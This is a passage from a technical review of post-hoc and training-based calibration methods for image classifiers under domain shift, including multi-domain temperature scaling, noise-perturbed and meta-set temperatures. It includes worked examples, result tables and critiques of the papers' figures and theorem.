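3. Find the weights $\theta$ that best predict these temperatures from the features, by least squares:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\bigl(\langle \Psi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle - \hat T_k\bigr)^2$$

4. For a new input $x$, compute $T(x) = \langle \Psi(x),\hat\theta\rangle$, divide the logits by it and apply the softmax.

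Here $\langle \Psi(x),\theta\rangle$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Step 4 needs neither a class label nor a domain label, so the method can run on a hospital that supplied no data. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix prints the features of a calibration image in step 4. The main text of the final version has the correct formula, with the features of the new input.)

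It helps to ask what step 3 would produce if the regression could use any function of the features. Least squares then gives the average target among inputs with the same features:

$$T(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid \Psi(x))\,\hat T_k$$

An image that is 70% likely to come from domain A and 30% likely to come from domain B gets the temperature $0.7\,\hat T_A + 0.3\,\hat T_B$. MD-TS approximates this weighted average with a linear function of the features, so it implicitly estimates how likely each domain is. If the features carry no information about the domain, every image gets roughly the same temperature and MD-TS has no advantage over pooling.

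The regression has only as many distinct targets as there are domains. One of the experiments below has four domains, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Thousands of images help the regression tell those domains apart, but they supply only four target temperatures. All images from a domain share the same target, so the regression can't learn from the targets that a blurred image needs a higher temperature than a sharp one from the same domain.

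### One feature and two domains

Take a two-class network with a single feature $z$, plus a constant feature so that the fitted line need not pass through zero. Every image in domain A has $z = 0$ and the domain's temperature is 1.2. Every image in domain B has $z = 1$ and the temperature is 2.0. Least squares gives

$$T(z) = 1.2 + 0.8z$$

Suppose the two logits differ by 2. The confidence is then $1/(1 + e^{-2/T})$. The table compares MD-TS with a pooled temperature of 1.5.

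| $z$ | $T(z)$ | Confidence, MD-TS | Confidence, pooled $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (domain A) | 1.2 | 0.841 | 0.791 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| 1 (domain B) | 2.0 | 0.731 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.671 | 0.791 |

The pooled temperature makes the network underconfident by 5 points in A and overconfident by 6 points in B. At $z = 0.5$ the two methods differ by just over one point, so a new domain halfway between the known ones would hardly benefit from MD-TS. At $z = 2$ they differ by 12 points, and we can't tell from the calibration data which is right, because a line fits any two domains exactly, whether or not the relationship is linear. A regression on the logarithm of the temperature would match both domains equally well and give $T = 3.33$ at $z = 2$, for a confidence of 0.646.

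### Nothing keeps the temperature positive

In the other direction, the line reaches $T = 0$ at $z = -1.5$, where step 4 divides by zero. Before that point, the confidence is already too close to 1 to be useful. It is 0.993 at $z = -1$, where the temperature is 0.4, and indistinguishable from 1 at $z = -1.4$. Below $z = -1.5$ the temperature is negative, which reverses the order of the logits. At $z = -3$, the temperature is $-1.2$ and the class that the network ranked first gets a probability of 0.159. The published formula reports the largest probability as the confidence, so it would give 0.841, which is the other class's probability.

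Yu and colleagues say their map sends inputs to positive temperatures, but the least-squares problem does not require the temperatures to be positive, and the paper mentions no floor or clipping. It also reports no negative predictions. In its plot for ImageNet-C, the average predicted temperatures on known domains lie between roughly 1.0 and 1.8, well above zero. Negative predictions are a risk for inputs unlike any in the calibration data, and the method is designed for such inputs.

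Other work on predicted temperatures does include safeguards. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) reports that training a network to output temperatures was unstable, with exploding gradients at low temperatures. Its remedy passes the network's output $x$ through a shifted softplus function,

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+e^x)+s}{\ln 2+s}$$

where $s$ is a small positive constant. The result never falls below a small positive floor, equals 1 at $x = 0$ and grows about linearly for large $x$. In *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022), a small network predicts $1/T$ through a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. That keeps $T$ positive, but it also keeps $T$ above 1, so this version can lower confidence and never raise it.

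The simplest fix for MD-TS would be to clip its predictions to the range of the fitted temperatures, here 1.2 to 2.0. Clipping would also rule out the extrapolation to 2.8 at $z = 2$, which might have been correct.

### Three datasets

The main experiments use three image datasets with very different kinds of domain.

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and frost, each at five levels of severity. Together with the clean photographs, these make 76 domains. The networks were already trained on ordinary ImageNet, and the test uses 200 of its classes. The 31 calibration domains are the clean photographs and the corruptions at severities 1 and 5, and the 45 unseen domains are the corruptions at severities 2, 3 and 4. Every kind of corruption therefore appears in the calibration data in both a milder and a stronger form than in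 the test.

WILDS-RxRx1 contains fluorescence-microscope images of cells, and each laboratory experiment is a domain. Four experiments serve for calibration and fourteen for testing.

GLDv2 is a landmark-recognition dataset arranged for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. Each of its 823 clients is a domain. The team trained the model on 500 clients and kept the 44 others that had at least 300 images, using 30 for calibration and 14 for testing.

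For each dataset, the team fitted the calibrators on a random half of the images from the calibration domains and used the other half to measure calibration on known domains. The table gives per-domain ECE in percent.

| Dataset and network | Known: pooled | Known: MD-TS | Unseen: none | Unseen: pooled | Unseen: MD-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 5.80 | 3.84 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
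| ImageNet-C, EfficientNet-b1 | 6.12 | 3.99 | 6.54 | 4.87 | 4.05 |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | 6.99 | 3.86 | 6.32 | 6.50 | 4.30 |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base | 4.34 | 3.76 | 4.09 | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 9.83 | 2.85 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | 9.39 | 3.13 | 20.71 | 11.80 | 5.07 |
| RxRx1, DenseNet-121 | 8.91 | 2.94 | 24.49 | 13.08 | 5.38 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 11.61 | 9.90 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |
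| GLDv2, BiT-M-R50 | 11.31 | 9.78 | 13.91 | 9.83 | 9.16 |
| GLDv2, ViT-Small | 11.12 | 9.75 | 11.00 | 9.65 | 9.01 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its running text attributes some of EfficientNet's ImageNet-C results to BiT-M-R50 and the reverse.

MD-TS has the lower average in all ten rows, on both known and unseen domains, but the size of the gain varies widely. On unseen domains, the gain averages 7.7 points on RxRx1, 1.1 on ImageNet-C and 0.8 on GLDv2, and is only 0.15 for ViT-Base on ImageNet-C.

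Calibration errors cancel between domains in real data too, as BiT-M-R50 on ImageNet-C shows. Without calibration, its ECE on the known domains is 0.90% when the domains are merged and 6.93% when computed per domain. The pooled temperature barely changes either figure (0.89% and 6.99%), as in the earlier two-domain example. MD-TS reduces the per-domain ECE to 3.86%.

On RxRx1 the pooled temperature fails differently. With ResNet-50, its ECE on the unseen experiments is 13.51% when they are merged and 13.78% per domain, so the errors must mostly be in the same direction. This is probably because the calibration experiments are harder. Before calibration, the network's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 34 points on those experiments and by 26 on the unseen ones. If the network was overconfident on both, a temperature high enough for the calibration experiments would be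 too high for the unseen ones and make the network underconfident there. MD-TS can avoid this if a new experiment's features are closer to those of the easier calibration experiments than to those of the harder ones.

So the largest gain occurs on the dataset with the fewest calibration domains. Four temperatures were enough there, which suggests that the number of domains matters less than how well an input's features predict the correction it needs.

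Yu and colleagues also compared MD-TS with several methods that ignore domains. Isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence using a fitted curve that never decreases, had an ECE of 8.99% on the unseen RxRx1 experiments with ResNet-50, well below the pooled temperature's 13.78%. Part of MD-TS's lead over the pooled temperature may therefore come from the weakness of using a single temperature, not from the value of domain information. The isotonic figure calls for some caution because it is lower than the 11.67% reported for the known experiments, whereas the temperature methods had higher ECE on the unseen experiments. An ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, had an ECE of 8.80% on RxRx1 and 9.98% on GLDv2, where MD-TS had 9.76%.

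The difference between MD-TS and the pooled temperature was much smaller in the one test on text, which used Amazon product reviews and a small language model called DistilBERT. ECE on unseen domains was 29.89% without calibration, 7.77% with the pooled temperature and 7.59% with MD-TS.

### How much of the remaining error is noise

The ImageNet-C experiments use 100 bins and about 10,000 images per unseen domain. With that setup, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated network an average measured ECE of about 3% if its confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1. For a GLDv2 client with 300 images in 20 bins, the figure would be about 8%. Real confidences bunch together, which lowers these figures, and larger clients have less noise. Even so, MD-TS's scores of 3.9% to 4.6% on ImageNet-C and 9.0% to 9.8% on GLDv2 must include a good deal of noise. This noise inflates both methods' scores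 and tends to shrink the difference between them.

A second experiment avoids the problem by using no bins. If a network is calibrated on a domain, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so the average confidence can be used to predict accuracy without labels from that domain. The table gives the average absolute error of these predictions on unseen domains, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | No calibration | Pooled temperature | MD-TS |
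|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 5.15 | 3.96 | 1.70 |
| ImageNet-C, BiT-M-R50 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 1.66 |
| RxRx1, ResNet-50 | 26.20 | 13.66 | 4.76 |
| RxRx1, ResNeXt-50 | 20.72 | 12.88 | 4.78 |
| GLDv2, ResNet-50 | 9.72 | 9.40 | 8.08 |
| GLDv2, BiT-M-R50 | 12.30 | 7.34 | 6.37 |

On ImageNet-C, MD-TS cuts the error of the ResNet-50 forecast by 57% but ECE by only 20%. MD-TS therefore improves the average confidence of a domain more than the ECE table shows.

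Results on GLDv2 are worse by this measure. With 300 images, chance alone would move a client's accuracy by about two points on average, so forecasting errors of six to eight points mostly reflect real differences between clients. With ResNet-50, MD-TS's error is only 1.3 points lower than the pooled temperature's 9.4. The photographs' features apparently do little to predict how hard one client's pictures are compared with another's.

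One of the paper's ECE figures is probably a copying mistake. For uncalibrated ResNet-50 on the known RxRx1 experiments, the paper reports an ECE of 26.22%, identical to the figure for unseen experiments, and a forecasting error of 33.65 points. These can't both be right, because within one domain the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in that average but not in ECE. This doesn't affect the comparison of MD-TS with the pooled temperature.

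The Brier score changes little. With ResNet-50 on unseen domains, it falls from 0.528 to 0.525 on ImageNet-C, from 0.841 to 0.813 on RxRx1 and from 0.792 to 0.791 on GLDv2. Small changes are expected because squaring turns a confidence error of 0.05 into 0.0025. A method that chose the right temperature for each input could also have made the forecasts more informative and lowered the score further, but there is almost no sign of this on GLDv2.

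### The type of regression hardly matters

A linear model is a crude description of how temperature depends on thousands of features, so the team tried four other regressions on RxRx1. Ridge regression penalises large weights, and Huber regression limits the influence of outliers. Kernel ridge regression can fit curves. Nearest-neighbour regression averages the temperatures assigned to the most similar calibration images. The table gives per-domain ECE on the unseen experiments.

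| Network | Least squares | Ridge | Huber | Kernel ridge | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 4.99 | 5.44 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 5.07 | 5.06 | 5.02 | 4.94 | 5.36 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.36 | 5.20 | 5.47 |

Kernel ridge regression did best for all three networks, but beat least squares by at most 0.26 points. A two-layer neural network did slightly worse than least squares, at 5.62% against 5.25% with ResNet-50. All three methods had far lower errors than the pooled temperature, which gave 11.8% to 13.8%.

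Nearest-neighbour regression averages temperatures fitted to real domains, so it can never return a negative temperature or any other value outside the fitted range. The paper does not discuss this property. On RxRx1, using nearest-neighbour regression raises ECE by between 0.09 and 0.29 points. This increase is small, but the experiment contains no domain far enough from the others to show how much the restricted range helps.

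Least squares has no settings to tune and runs quickly. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, all of MD-TS took 49.7 seconds, while fitting the pooled temperature took 7.8 seconds. Both are negligible compared with the time needed to train the network.

### Where MD-TS loses

In each dataset, MD-TS beats the pooled temperature on more than half of the unseen domains and is slightly worse on the rest. The big improvements are on domains where the pooled temperature does badly, with an ECE above 8%. This fits the one-feature example, where the pooled temperature already suits a domain near the middle, so the regression can only add error there. The gain should also depend on how varied the domains are. Yu and colleagues note in their preprint that the pooled temperature performs better when there are fewer domains.

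MD-TS has a smaller advantage on ImageNet-C, and sometimes does worse than a pooled temperature, when ECE is measured on merged data. With ViT-Base, ECE on the merged unseen domains is 1.91% with the pooled temperature and 2.09% with MD-TS. On the merged known domains, MD-TS is worse for three of the four networks, because the pooled temperature is fitted to that same mixture. Someone who cares only about average calibration over a fixed mix of known domains has little reason to use MD-TS.

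The most instructive failure came when the team split ImageNet-C differently, calibrating on the clean images and severities 1 to 4 and testing on severity 5. The regression then had to extrapolate to stronger corruption than any it was fitted on.

| Network | No calibration | Pooled temperature | MD-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.45 | 7.97 | 5.89 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.37 | 10.45 | 8.31 |
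| BiT-M-R50 | 9.05 | 11.01 | 7.71 |
| ViT-Base | 7.02 | 7.33 | 6.16 |

The pooled temperature makes calibration worse for three of the four networks. MD-TS calibrates all four networks better than the pooled temperature does, by 1.2 to 3.3 points, but EfficientNet-b1 is still better calibrated with no temperature scaling.

Yu and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-b1 behaves differently because its training included adversarial examples and heavy image augmentation, which make it more accurate on severe corruption. The other results suggest a likely mechanism. Across the clean images and severities 1 and 5, this network's uncalibrated ECE is 2.88% when the domains are merged and 6.78% per domain, so it must be overconfident in some domains and underconfident in others. The simplest explanation is that it is underconfident on mild corruption and overconfident on severe corruption. Calibrating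 on mostly mild images would then give a temperature below 1, which raises confidence and worsens calibration at severity 5. MD-TS would raise the temperature as the corruption gets worse, but not enough.

A user without labels from severity 5 would have had no warning of this. MD-TS worked as usual on the known domains of the same experiment, reducing EfficientNet-b1's ECE from 6.71% to 3.97%. The artificial severity scale also makes the extrapolation orderly, because the same fifteen corruptions keep getting stronger. Moving from photographs to drawings is a less orderly change, and a later re-test on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Digits-DG covers such shifts.

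### A bound for mixtures of known domains

Yu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about when good calibration on known domains carries over to an unseen one. A calibration map $h$ takes an input and returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of maps under consideration. For each domain $P_k$, let $h_k^\star$ be the map in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest ECE there. The risk of a map is its average distance from that best map:

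$$\varepsilon(h, P_k) = E_{x\sim P_k}\,\bigl|h_k^\star(x) - h(x)\bigr|$$

Now mix the $K$ known domains with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ that add up to 1, and call the result $P^\alpha$. For the fitted map $\hat h$ and an unseen domain $\tilde P$, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\varepsilon(\hat h,\tilde P) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\alpha_k\,\hat\varepsilon(\hat h,D_k) + \tfrac12\, d(P^{\hat\alpha},\tilde P) + \lambda(P^{\hat\alpha},\tilde P) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\text{Pdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\sqrt{nK}}\right)$$

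where $\hat\alpha$ are the weights that make the sum of the two middle terms smallest.

The sum over $k$ measures how far the fitted map is from the best map on each known domain's calibration data, with the most weight on the domains that most resemble the new one. MD-TS is meant to reduce this sum indirectly. It minimises squared errors in temperature, and a temperature close to $\hat T_k$ gives confidences close to those of domain $k$'s own calibrator.

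The divergence $d$ compares the input distributions of the new domain and the mixture. For any two maps in $\mathcal{H}$, there is a set of inputs on which they disagree by more than some threshold, and $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any such set. It does not depend on labels, so unlabelled inputs from the new domain are enough to estimate it.

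The coefficient ½ appears to be a mistake. The average disagreement between two maps is the integral, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that they disagree by more than the threshold. Two distributions can therefore give averages that differ by as much as $d$, so the coefficient should be 1. The ½ would be correct under a common definition of the divergence that is twice as large.

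The final term accounts for fitting on a finite sample. It shrinks with more domains or more images per domain, $n$, and grows with the pseudo-dimension $\text{Pdim}(\mathcal{H})$, a measure of how flexible the maps are. $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound is tighter when the new domain is close to a mixture of known ones. If a twenty-first hospital's scans are a mixture of those from the third and the seventh, some choice of weights makes $P^{\hat\alpha}$ match its inputs exactly, and $d$ is zero. Single domains and the equally weighted pool are special cases of these mixtures, so the best mixture matches at least as well as any of them. Severity 5 is not a mixture of severities 1 to 4, so the theorem guarantees little there.

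That leaves $\lambda$, the discrepancy between the best corrections for the two distributions. Let $h^\star$ be the single map that does best on the mixture and the new domain together. Then

$$\lambda(P^{\alpha},\tilde P) = \varepsilon(h^\star,P^{\alpha}) + \varepsilon(h^\star,\tilde P)$$

The term $\lambda$ is small only if one map can suit both domains. In domain A of the worked example, where $z = 0$, the correct confidence for a logit gap of 2 is 0.841. If a new hospital's images look exactly the same to the network, $d$ is zero, but the network's answers there might be right only 65% of the time. Any confidence between 0.65 and 0.841 would then miss the two targets by a total of 0.191, so $\lambda$ would be 0.191. If the network were instead right 84.1% of the time at the new hospital, $\lambda$ would be zero. The unlabelled images would be identical in both cases, so $\lambda$ cannot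 be determined from them alone.

The theorem also gives only limited support to MD-TS in particular, because it holds for any fitted map, including a pooled temperature, and uses weights $\hat\alpha$ that the algorithm never computes. MD-TS fits the known domains better than a pooled temperature does, which lowers the sum over those domains. But it has thousands of parameters rather than one, which raises the final term, and a richer set of maps can also increase $d$. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

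One step of the proof also requires the domain to be identifiable from the inputs. The step assumes that the best map for a mixture of domains matches the best map for each domain in it, which is impossible when two domains have the same inputs but different accuracies.

Estimating $\lambda$ would take labelled data from the new domain, and anyone who has such labels can fit a temperature on them directly.

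## Artificial domains and methods that need no domain labels

MD-TS and the clustering methods need labelled data from several real domains, but a developer often has data from only one. Even several domains help only if they resemble the shifts that come later, which Roschewitz and colleagues consider a highly impractical assumption. A developer can instead make artificial domains by altering the available images, or do without domains and look for some other sign that the network's confidence is too high.

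### Adding noise to the validation images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, left temperature scaling alone and changed the images used to fit it. For a classifier with $C$ classes and accuracy $A$ on its validation set, their procedure is:

1. Choose ten target accuracies, evenly spaced from $1/C$, which guessing would achieve, up to $A$.
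2. For each target, add Gaussian noise to every pixel of the validation images, and adjust its variance until the classifier's accuracy matches the target.
3. Merge the ten noisy copies, keeping the original labels.
4. Fit one temperature on the merged set by minimising log loss.

This gives a pooled temperature whose calibration domains are ten levels of noise. It needs nothing from the test domain and works on a single image. Other calibrators can use the same noisy images.

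Because the target accuracies are evenly spaced, the classifier's average accuracy on the merged set is $(A + 1/C)/2$. With ten classes and $A = 0.9$, that is 0.5. The method therefore amounts to a guess that the classifier will be right about half the time. The noise should make the classifier wrong about as often and as confidently as the new domain does, but it doesn't have to look like the real shift. On data close to the training data, the temperature will be too high and the classifier will be underconfident.

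The team tested four networks on rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed images. These networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The team also tested seven ImageNet networks on images with corruptions such as blur, frost and noise. The table shows the average ECE over the networks, in percent.

| Calibrator | CIFAR-10 networks | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 11.3 |
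| Temperature, clean images | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| Temperature, noisy images | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Isotonic regression, clean images | 17.5 | 13.9 |
| Isotonic regression, noisy images | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Fitting the temperature on noisy images lowered ECE for nine of the eleven networks. The two exceptions were both on ImageNet: ResNet-50, where ECE barely changed, and VGG19, where it doubled from 4.5% to 9.3%, worse than the 5.7% without calibration. In a more realistic test, on photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, fitting on noisy images improved every calibrator for the one network reported.

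The averages in the table probably overstate how well the perturbed temperature works. For each kind of distortion, Tomani and colleagues merged ten strengths, from none to extreme, before computing ECE, so underconfidence on mild distortions can cancel overconfidence on severe ones. When they separated the strengths on ImageNet, the perturbed temperature's ECE on undistorted images was about as high as with no calibration. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, describe its effect on such images as worse than no calibration.

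Isotonic regression kept its good calibration on undistorted images. An isotonic curve can lower the middling confidences, which are common on noisy images, and leave the highest ones unchanged, whereas a single temperature has to compromise between clean and noisy images. Isotonic regression also has the lowest average ECE in the table, but for all eleven networks, log loss under distortion is lower with the perturbed temperature than with isotonic regression on the same noisy images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the log loss is 2.65 with the perturbed temperature and 2.93 with isotonic regression, and an ordinary temperature also scores 2.65. On ImageNet, then, the noise improved ECE slightly but barely improved the forecasts as a whole. A later re-test on PACS and three other datasets includes the perturbed temperature among its baselines.

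### Learning temperatures from a whole test set

A perturbed temperature is the same for every test set, however mild or severe the shift. Wang, Chen and Su (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, instead train a network to choose temperatures for each test set from the pattern of confidences in it. Each training example for this network is an entire dataset, made by transforming the labelled validation images. These copies are called meta-sets, and each serves as an artificial domain. The method has five steps:

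1. Create many meta-sets by applying different changes of geometry and colour to the validation images.
2. Sort the images of a meta-set by predicted class, and divide each class into low-, medium- and high-confidence subgroups. For every subgroup, compute the mean and variance of each class probability. Ten classes give 30 subgroups, with 300 means and 300 variances.
3. Feed these numbers to a small neural network that outputs one temperature per class. Divide each image's logits by the temperature of its predicted class.
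4. Sort the images again, this time into ten confidence levels, and compute the same statistics. A second network turns these 100 means and 100 variances into one temperature per level. Divide the logits from step 3 by the temperature for the image's level.
5. Train both networks together across all meta-sets, using the known labels.

The scaling is "cascaded" because step 4 works on the output of step 3. The two divisions multiply, so an image with predicted class $\hat y$ and confidence level $m$ gets the temperature

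$$T(x) = t^{\text{class}}_{\hat y}\; t^{\text{level}}_{m}$$

If the class temperature is 1.5 and the level temperature is 1.2, the image's temperature is 1.8. Like any temperature, it leaves the predicted class unchanged. Ten classes and ten levels allow 100 different temperatures in one test set.

The training loss is ECE itself, measured after each stage:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\text{ECE}_{\text{class}} + 0.6\,\text{ECE}_{\text{level}}$$

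On a new domain, the networks need only the confidence statistics, which are computed from predictions on a batch of unlabelled images from that domain. The method is therefore a form of unsupervised domain adaptation, although the classifier never changes. The batch must be large. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, step 2 creates 600 subgroups, and a few hundred images would leave many of them empty.

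MD-TS had as few as four real domains to learn from, while this approach can create any number of artificial domains by transforming images. Whether the networks learn anything useful from them depends on how closely the transformed images resemble a real shift.

The table gives ECE in percent. DIGITAL-S, USPS and SVHN (photographed house numbers) are digit datasets other than MNIST, the handwritten digits used for training. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set built to resemble CIFAR-10, so its shift is mild. Datasets whose names end in "-C" contain artificially corrupted images.

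| Training data | Test data | No calibration | Source-only temperature | Perturbed temperature | Meta-set method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DIGITAL-S | 18.81 | 22.20 | 7.34 | 4.57 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 11.92 | 15.51 | 0.83 | 4.96 |
| MNIST | USPS | 22.60 | 25.54 | 9.55 | 4.54 |
| MNIST | USPS-C | 18.46 | 21.57 | 7.58 | 7.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 6.11 | 1.69 | 8.54 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1-C | 37.61 | 27.85 | 16.95 | 6.28 |
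| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-F | 14.71 | 8.57 | 3.94 | 2.83 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C | 21.69 | 12.41 | 6.92 | 3.84 |

A temperature fitted on clean MNIST digits makes calibration worse on all four digit tests. The perturbed temperature does much better on those tests, but it raises ECE on CIFAR-10.1 from 1.69% to 8.54%, as expected, since the method assumes frequent mistakes. The main advantage of the meta-set method over a fixed temperature is that it adapts to the test set. It does well on both mild and severe shifts, presumably because high confidences across a test set indicate that the images are easy.

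On SVHN the perturbed temperature has the lowest error by a wide margin, 0.83%, and the other four calibrators fitted on noisy images also beat the meta-set method. The 0.83% may be partly luck, since the same temperature leaves an error of 9.55% on USPS.

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation to measure what each part of the method contributes, but its figures disagree with the main results. For the full method, the ablation gives an ECE of 3.86% on DIGITAL-S instead of 4.57%, 3.69% on SVHN instead of 4.96%, and 1.04% on CIFAR-10.1 instead of 1.52%. All seven figures that appear in both places are lower in the ablation, by as much as 3.2 points on USPS-C, and the paper gives no reason. The comparison with the perturbed temperature has the same result with either set of figures, but the measured value of the separate stages depends on which set is used. Without the confidence-level stage,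 ECE on SVHN is 4.39%, which is worse than the full method's 3.69% in the ablation but better than its 4.96% in the main results.

The comparison also favours the new method in two ways. First, its networks minimise ECE, the measure used to judge it, while temperature scaling minimises log loss. The paper reports ECE and a class-by-class version of it, but neither log loss nor the Brier score. Second, the perturbed temperature is fitted on images with Gaussian noise, not on the meta-sets. The paper doesn't test a single temperature fitted on the merged meta-sets, which would match the pooled baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better artificial images and how much from the regression.

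### A temperature that depends on confidence

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use neither real nor artificial domains. They rank each prediction by its confidence. Let $q(x)$ be the share of calibration images whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. The temperature is

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b$$

and the team fits the two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ on clean labelled data by minimising log loss. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, the most confident predictions get a temperature of 0.8, the median prediction gets 1.8, and the least confident get almost 2.8. The method needs nothing from the test domain and can handle one image at a time.

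In the main test under shift, a vision transformer was calibrated on clean images and evaluated on CIFAR-100-C, which contains corrupted images in 100 classes. At the highest severity, ECE was 32.96% without calibration, 29.27% with temperature scaling and 9.89% with the new method. A competing method that uses samples from each test domain had an ECE of 15.62%. The new method also improved calibration on clean images, where noise had made the perturbed temperature perform worse.

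A likely explanation for this robustness is that the network is less confident on corrupted images, so more of them get low ranks and a high temperature. If so, the method should fail on a domain where the network is wrong but still very confident. Chakraborty and colleagues instead attribute the robustness to ranks, which stay stable when a shift rescales all the confidences. This is less likely because the method ranks each test image against the clean calibration images rather than other test images, so if a shift lowers every confidence, every $q(x)$ falls too.

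The improvement is also large partly because the baseline was unusually weak. On clean CIFAR-100 images, where temperature scaling normally works well, it reduced this network's ECE only from 10.79% to 9.43%, while the new method reached 2.26%. A straight line in $q$ worked best under shift. Replacing it with ten line segments left ECE on clean images almost unchanged, at 2.25%, but raised it to 10.64% on the most severe corruptions. As with Gong's cluster regression, the extra flexibility did not transfer to shifted data. The paper tests shift only with artificial corruptions, so its results don't show how the method performs when the domain changes from photographs to drawings or from one hospital to another.

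### Training on images without fine detail

Frequency-aware gradient rectification changes the classifier itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, start from the idea that networks rely on fine texture, which varies between domains, and become overconfident when that texture changes. During training, they remove fine detail from a random share of the images, much as strong JPEG compression does, so the network has to rely more on shapes.

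Blurring on its own made the network underconfident on ordinary images, so the training also tracks calibration on the unfiltered ones. At each step it computes two gradients, $g_{\text{main}}$ for the classification loss on all images and $g_{\text{cal}}$ for a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered images. If they point in conflicting directions, so that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

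$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\|g_{\text{cal}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{main}} = (3, -2)$ and $g_{\text{cal}} = (0, 1)$, the result is $(3, 0)$. To a first approximation, a small enough step in this direction improves classification without raising the calibration loss. The method needs no data from the test domain, but it requires training or fine-tuning the classifier, which takes about 18% longer than usual.

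On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the method reduced ECE on the shifted test images from 12.23% with ordinary training to 2.36%. Most of that gain came from its classification loss, dual focal loss, which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. Training with this loss but without the filtering and gradient correction gave an ECE of 2.74%.

Ordinary temperature scaling also closes most of the gap on Office-Home. The team trained on three of the dataset's four styles, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over all four choices of test style.

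| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.20 | 36.45 | 15.11 |
| Dual focal loss | 34.17 | 22.91 | 14.51 |
| Frequency-aware gradient rectification | 34.03 | 20.41 | 13.93 |

The new method is 16 points better than ordinary training before temperature scaling and 1.2 points better afterwards. The network trains on all three known styles, so the temperature is both source-only and pooled. Even the best combination has an error of 14%, compared with about 3% on the training styles.

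### Matching accuracy at each confidence level

*Expectation Consistency Loss* begins with a theorem about when calibration survives a covariate shift. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer on input $x$ is right. Accuracy at confidence $s$ is the same on the labelled data $C$ and the test domain $T$ if and only if

$$E_{x\sim P_C(x\mid s)}[r(x)] = E_{x\sim P_T(x\mid s)}[r(x)]$$

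The inputs may differ completely between domains, as long as those given the same confidence are equally likely, on average, to be classified correctly. Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 both to easy images, where it is right 90% of the time, and to hard ones, where it is right 60% of the time. If two thirds of these images are easy, its accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. In a domain where only half are easy, accuracy at the same confidence drops to 75%. If the classifier instead gave 0.9 to the easy images and 0.6 to the hard ones, it would stay calibrated for any mixture of the two.

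The method turns this condition into a training loss. An additional output of the network estimates $r(x)$, and the loss compares the average estimate on labelled and test-domain images within each confidence bin:

$$L = \sum_j \frac{n_j^T}{n^T}\,\bigl|\bar r_{C,j} - \bar r_{T,j}\bigr|$$

where $n_j^T/n^T$ is the share of test-domain images in bin $j$. The classifier minimises this loss together with its usual one. Training merges the labelled domains, so it needs no domain labels, but it does need unlabelled images from the test domain. A new domain therefore means training again.

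With networks trained on two digit datasets and tested on a third, the method had the lowest ECE in eight of nine comparisons. SVHN was the hardest case, where the small network LeNet-5 had an ECE of 61.9% without calibration, 61.3% with temperature scaling, 52.4% with PseudoCal and 21.5% with the new loss. Training with labels from SVHN gave 1.03%, so the new loss still left a large error.

The weak point is the estimate of $r(x)$, which the network learns from labelled images in the known domains and then applies to the new one. If it overestimates accuracy on unfamiliar images, the loss matches the wrong averages. The theorem also assumes covariate shift, so its guarantee does not cover cases like the chest X-rays.

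### A 2025 benchmark and the strength of simple baselines

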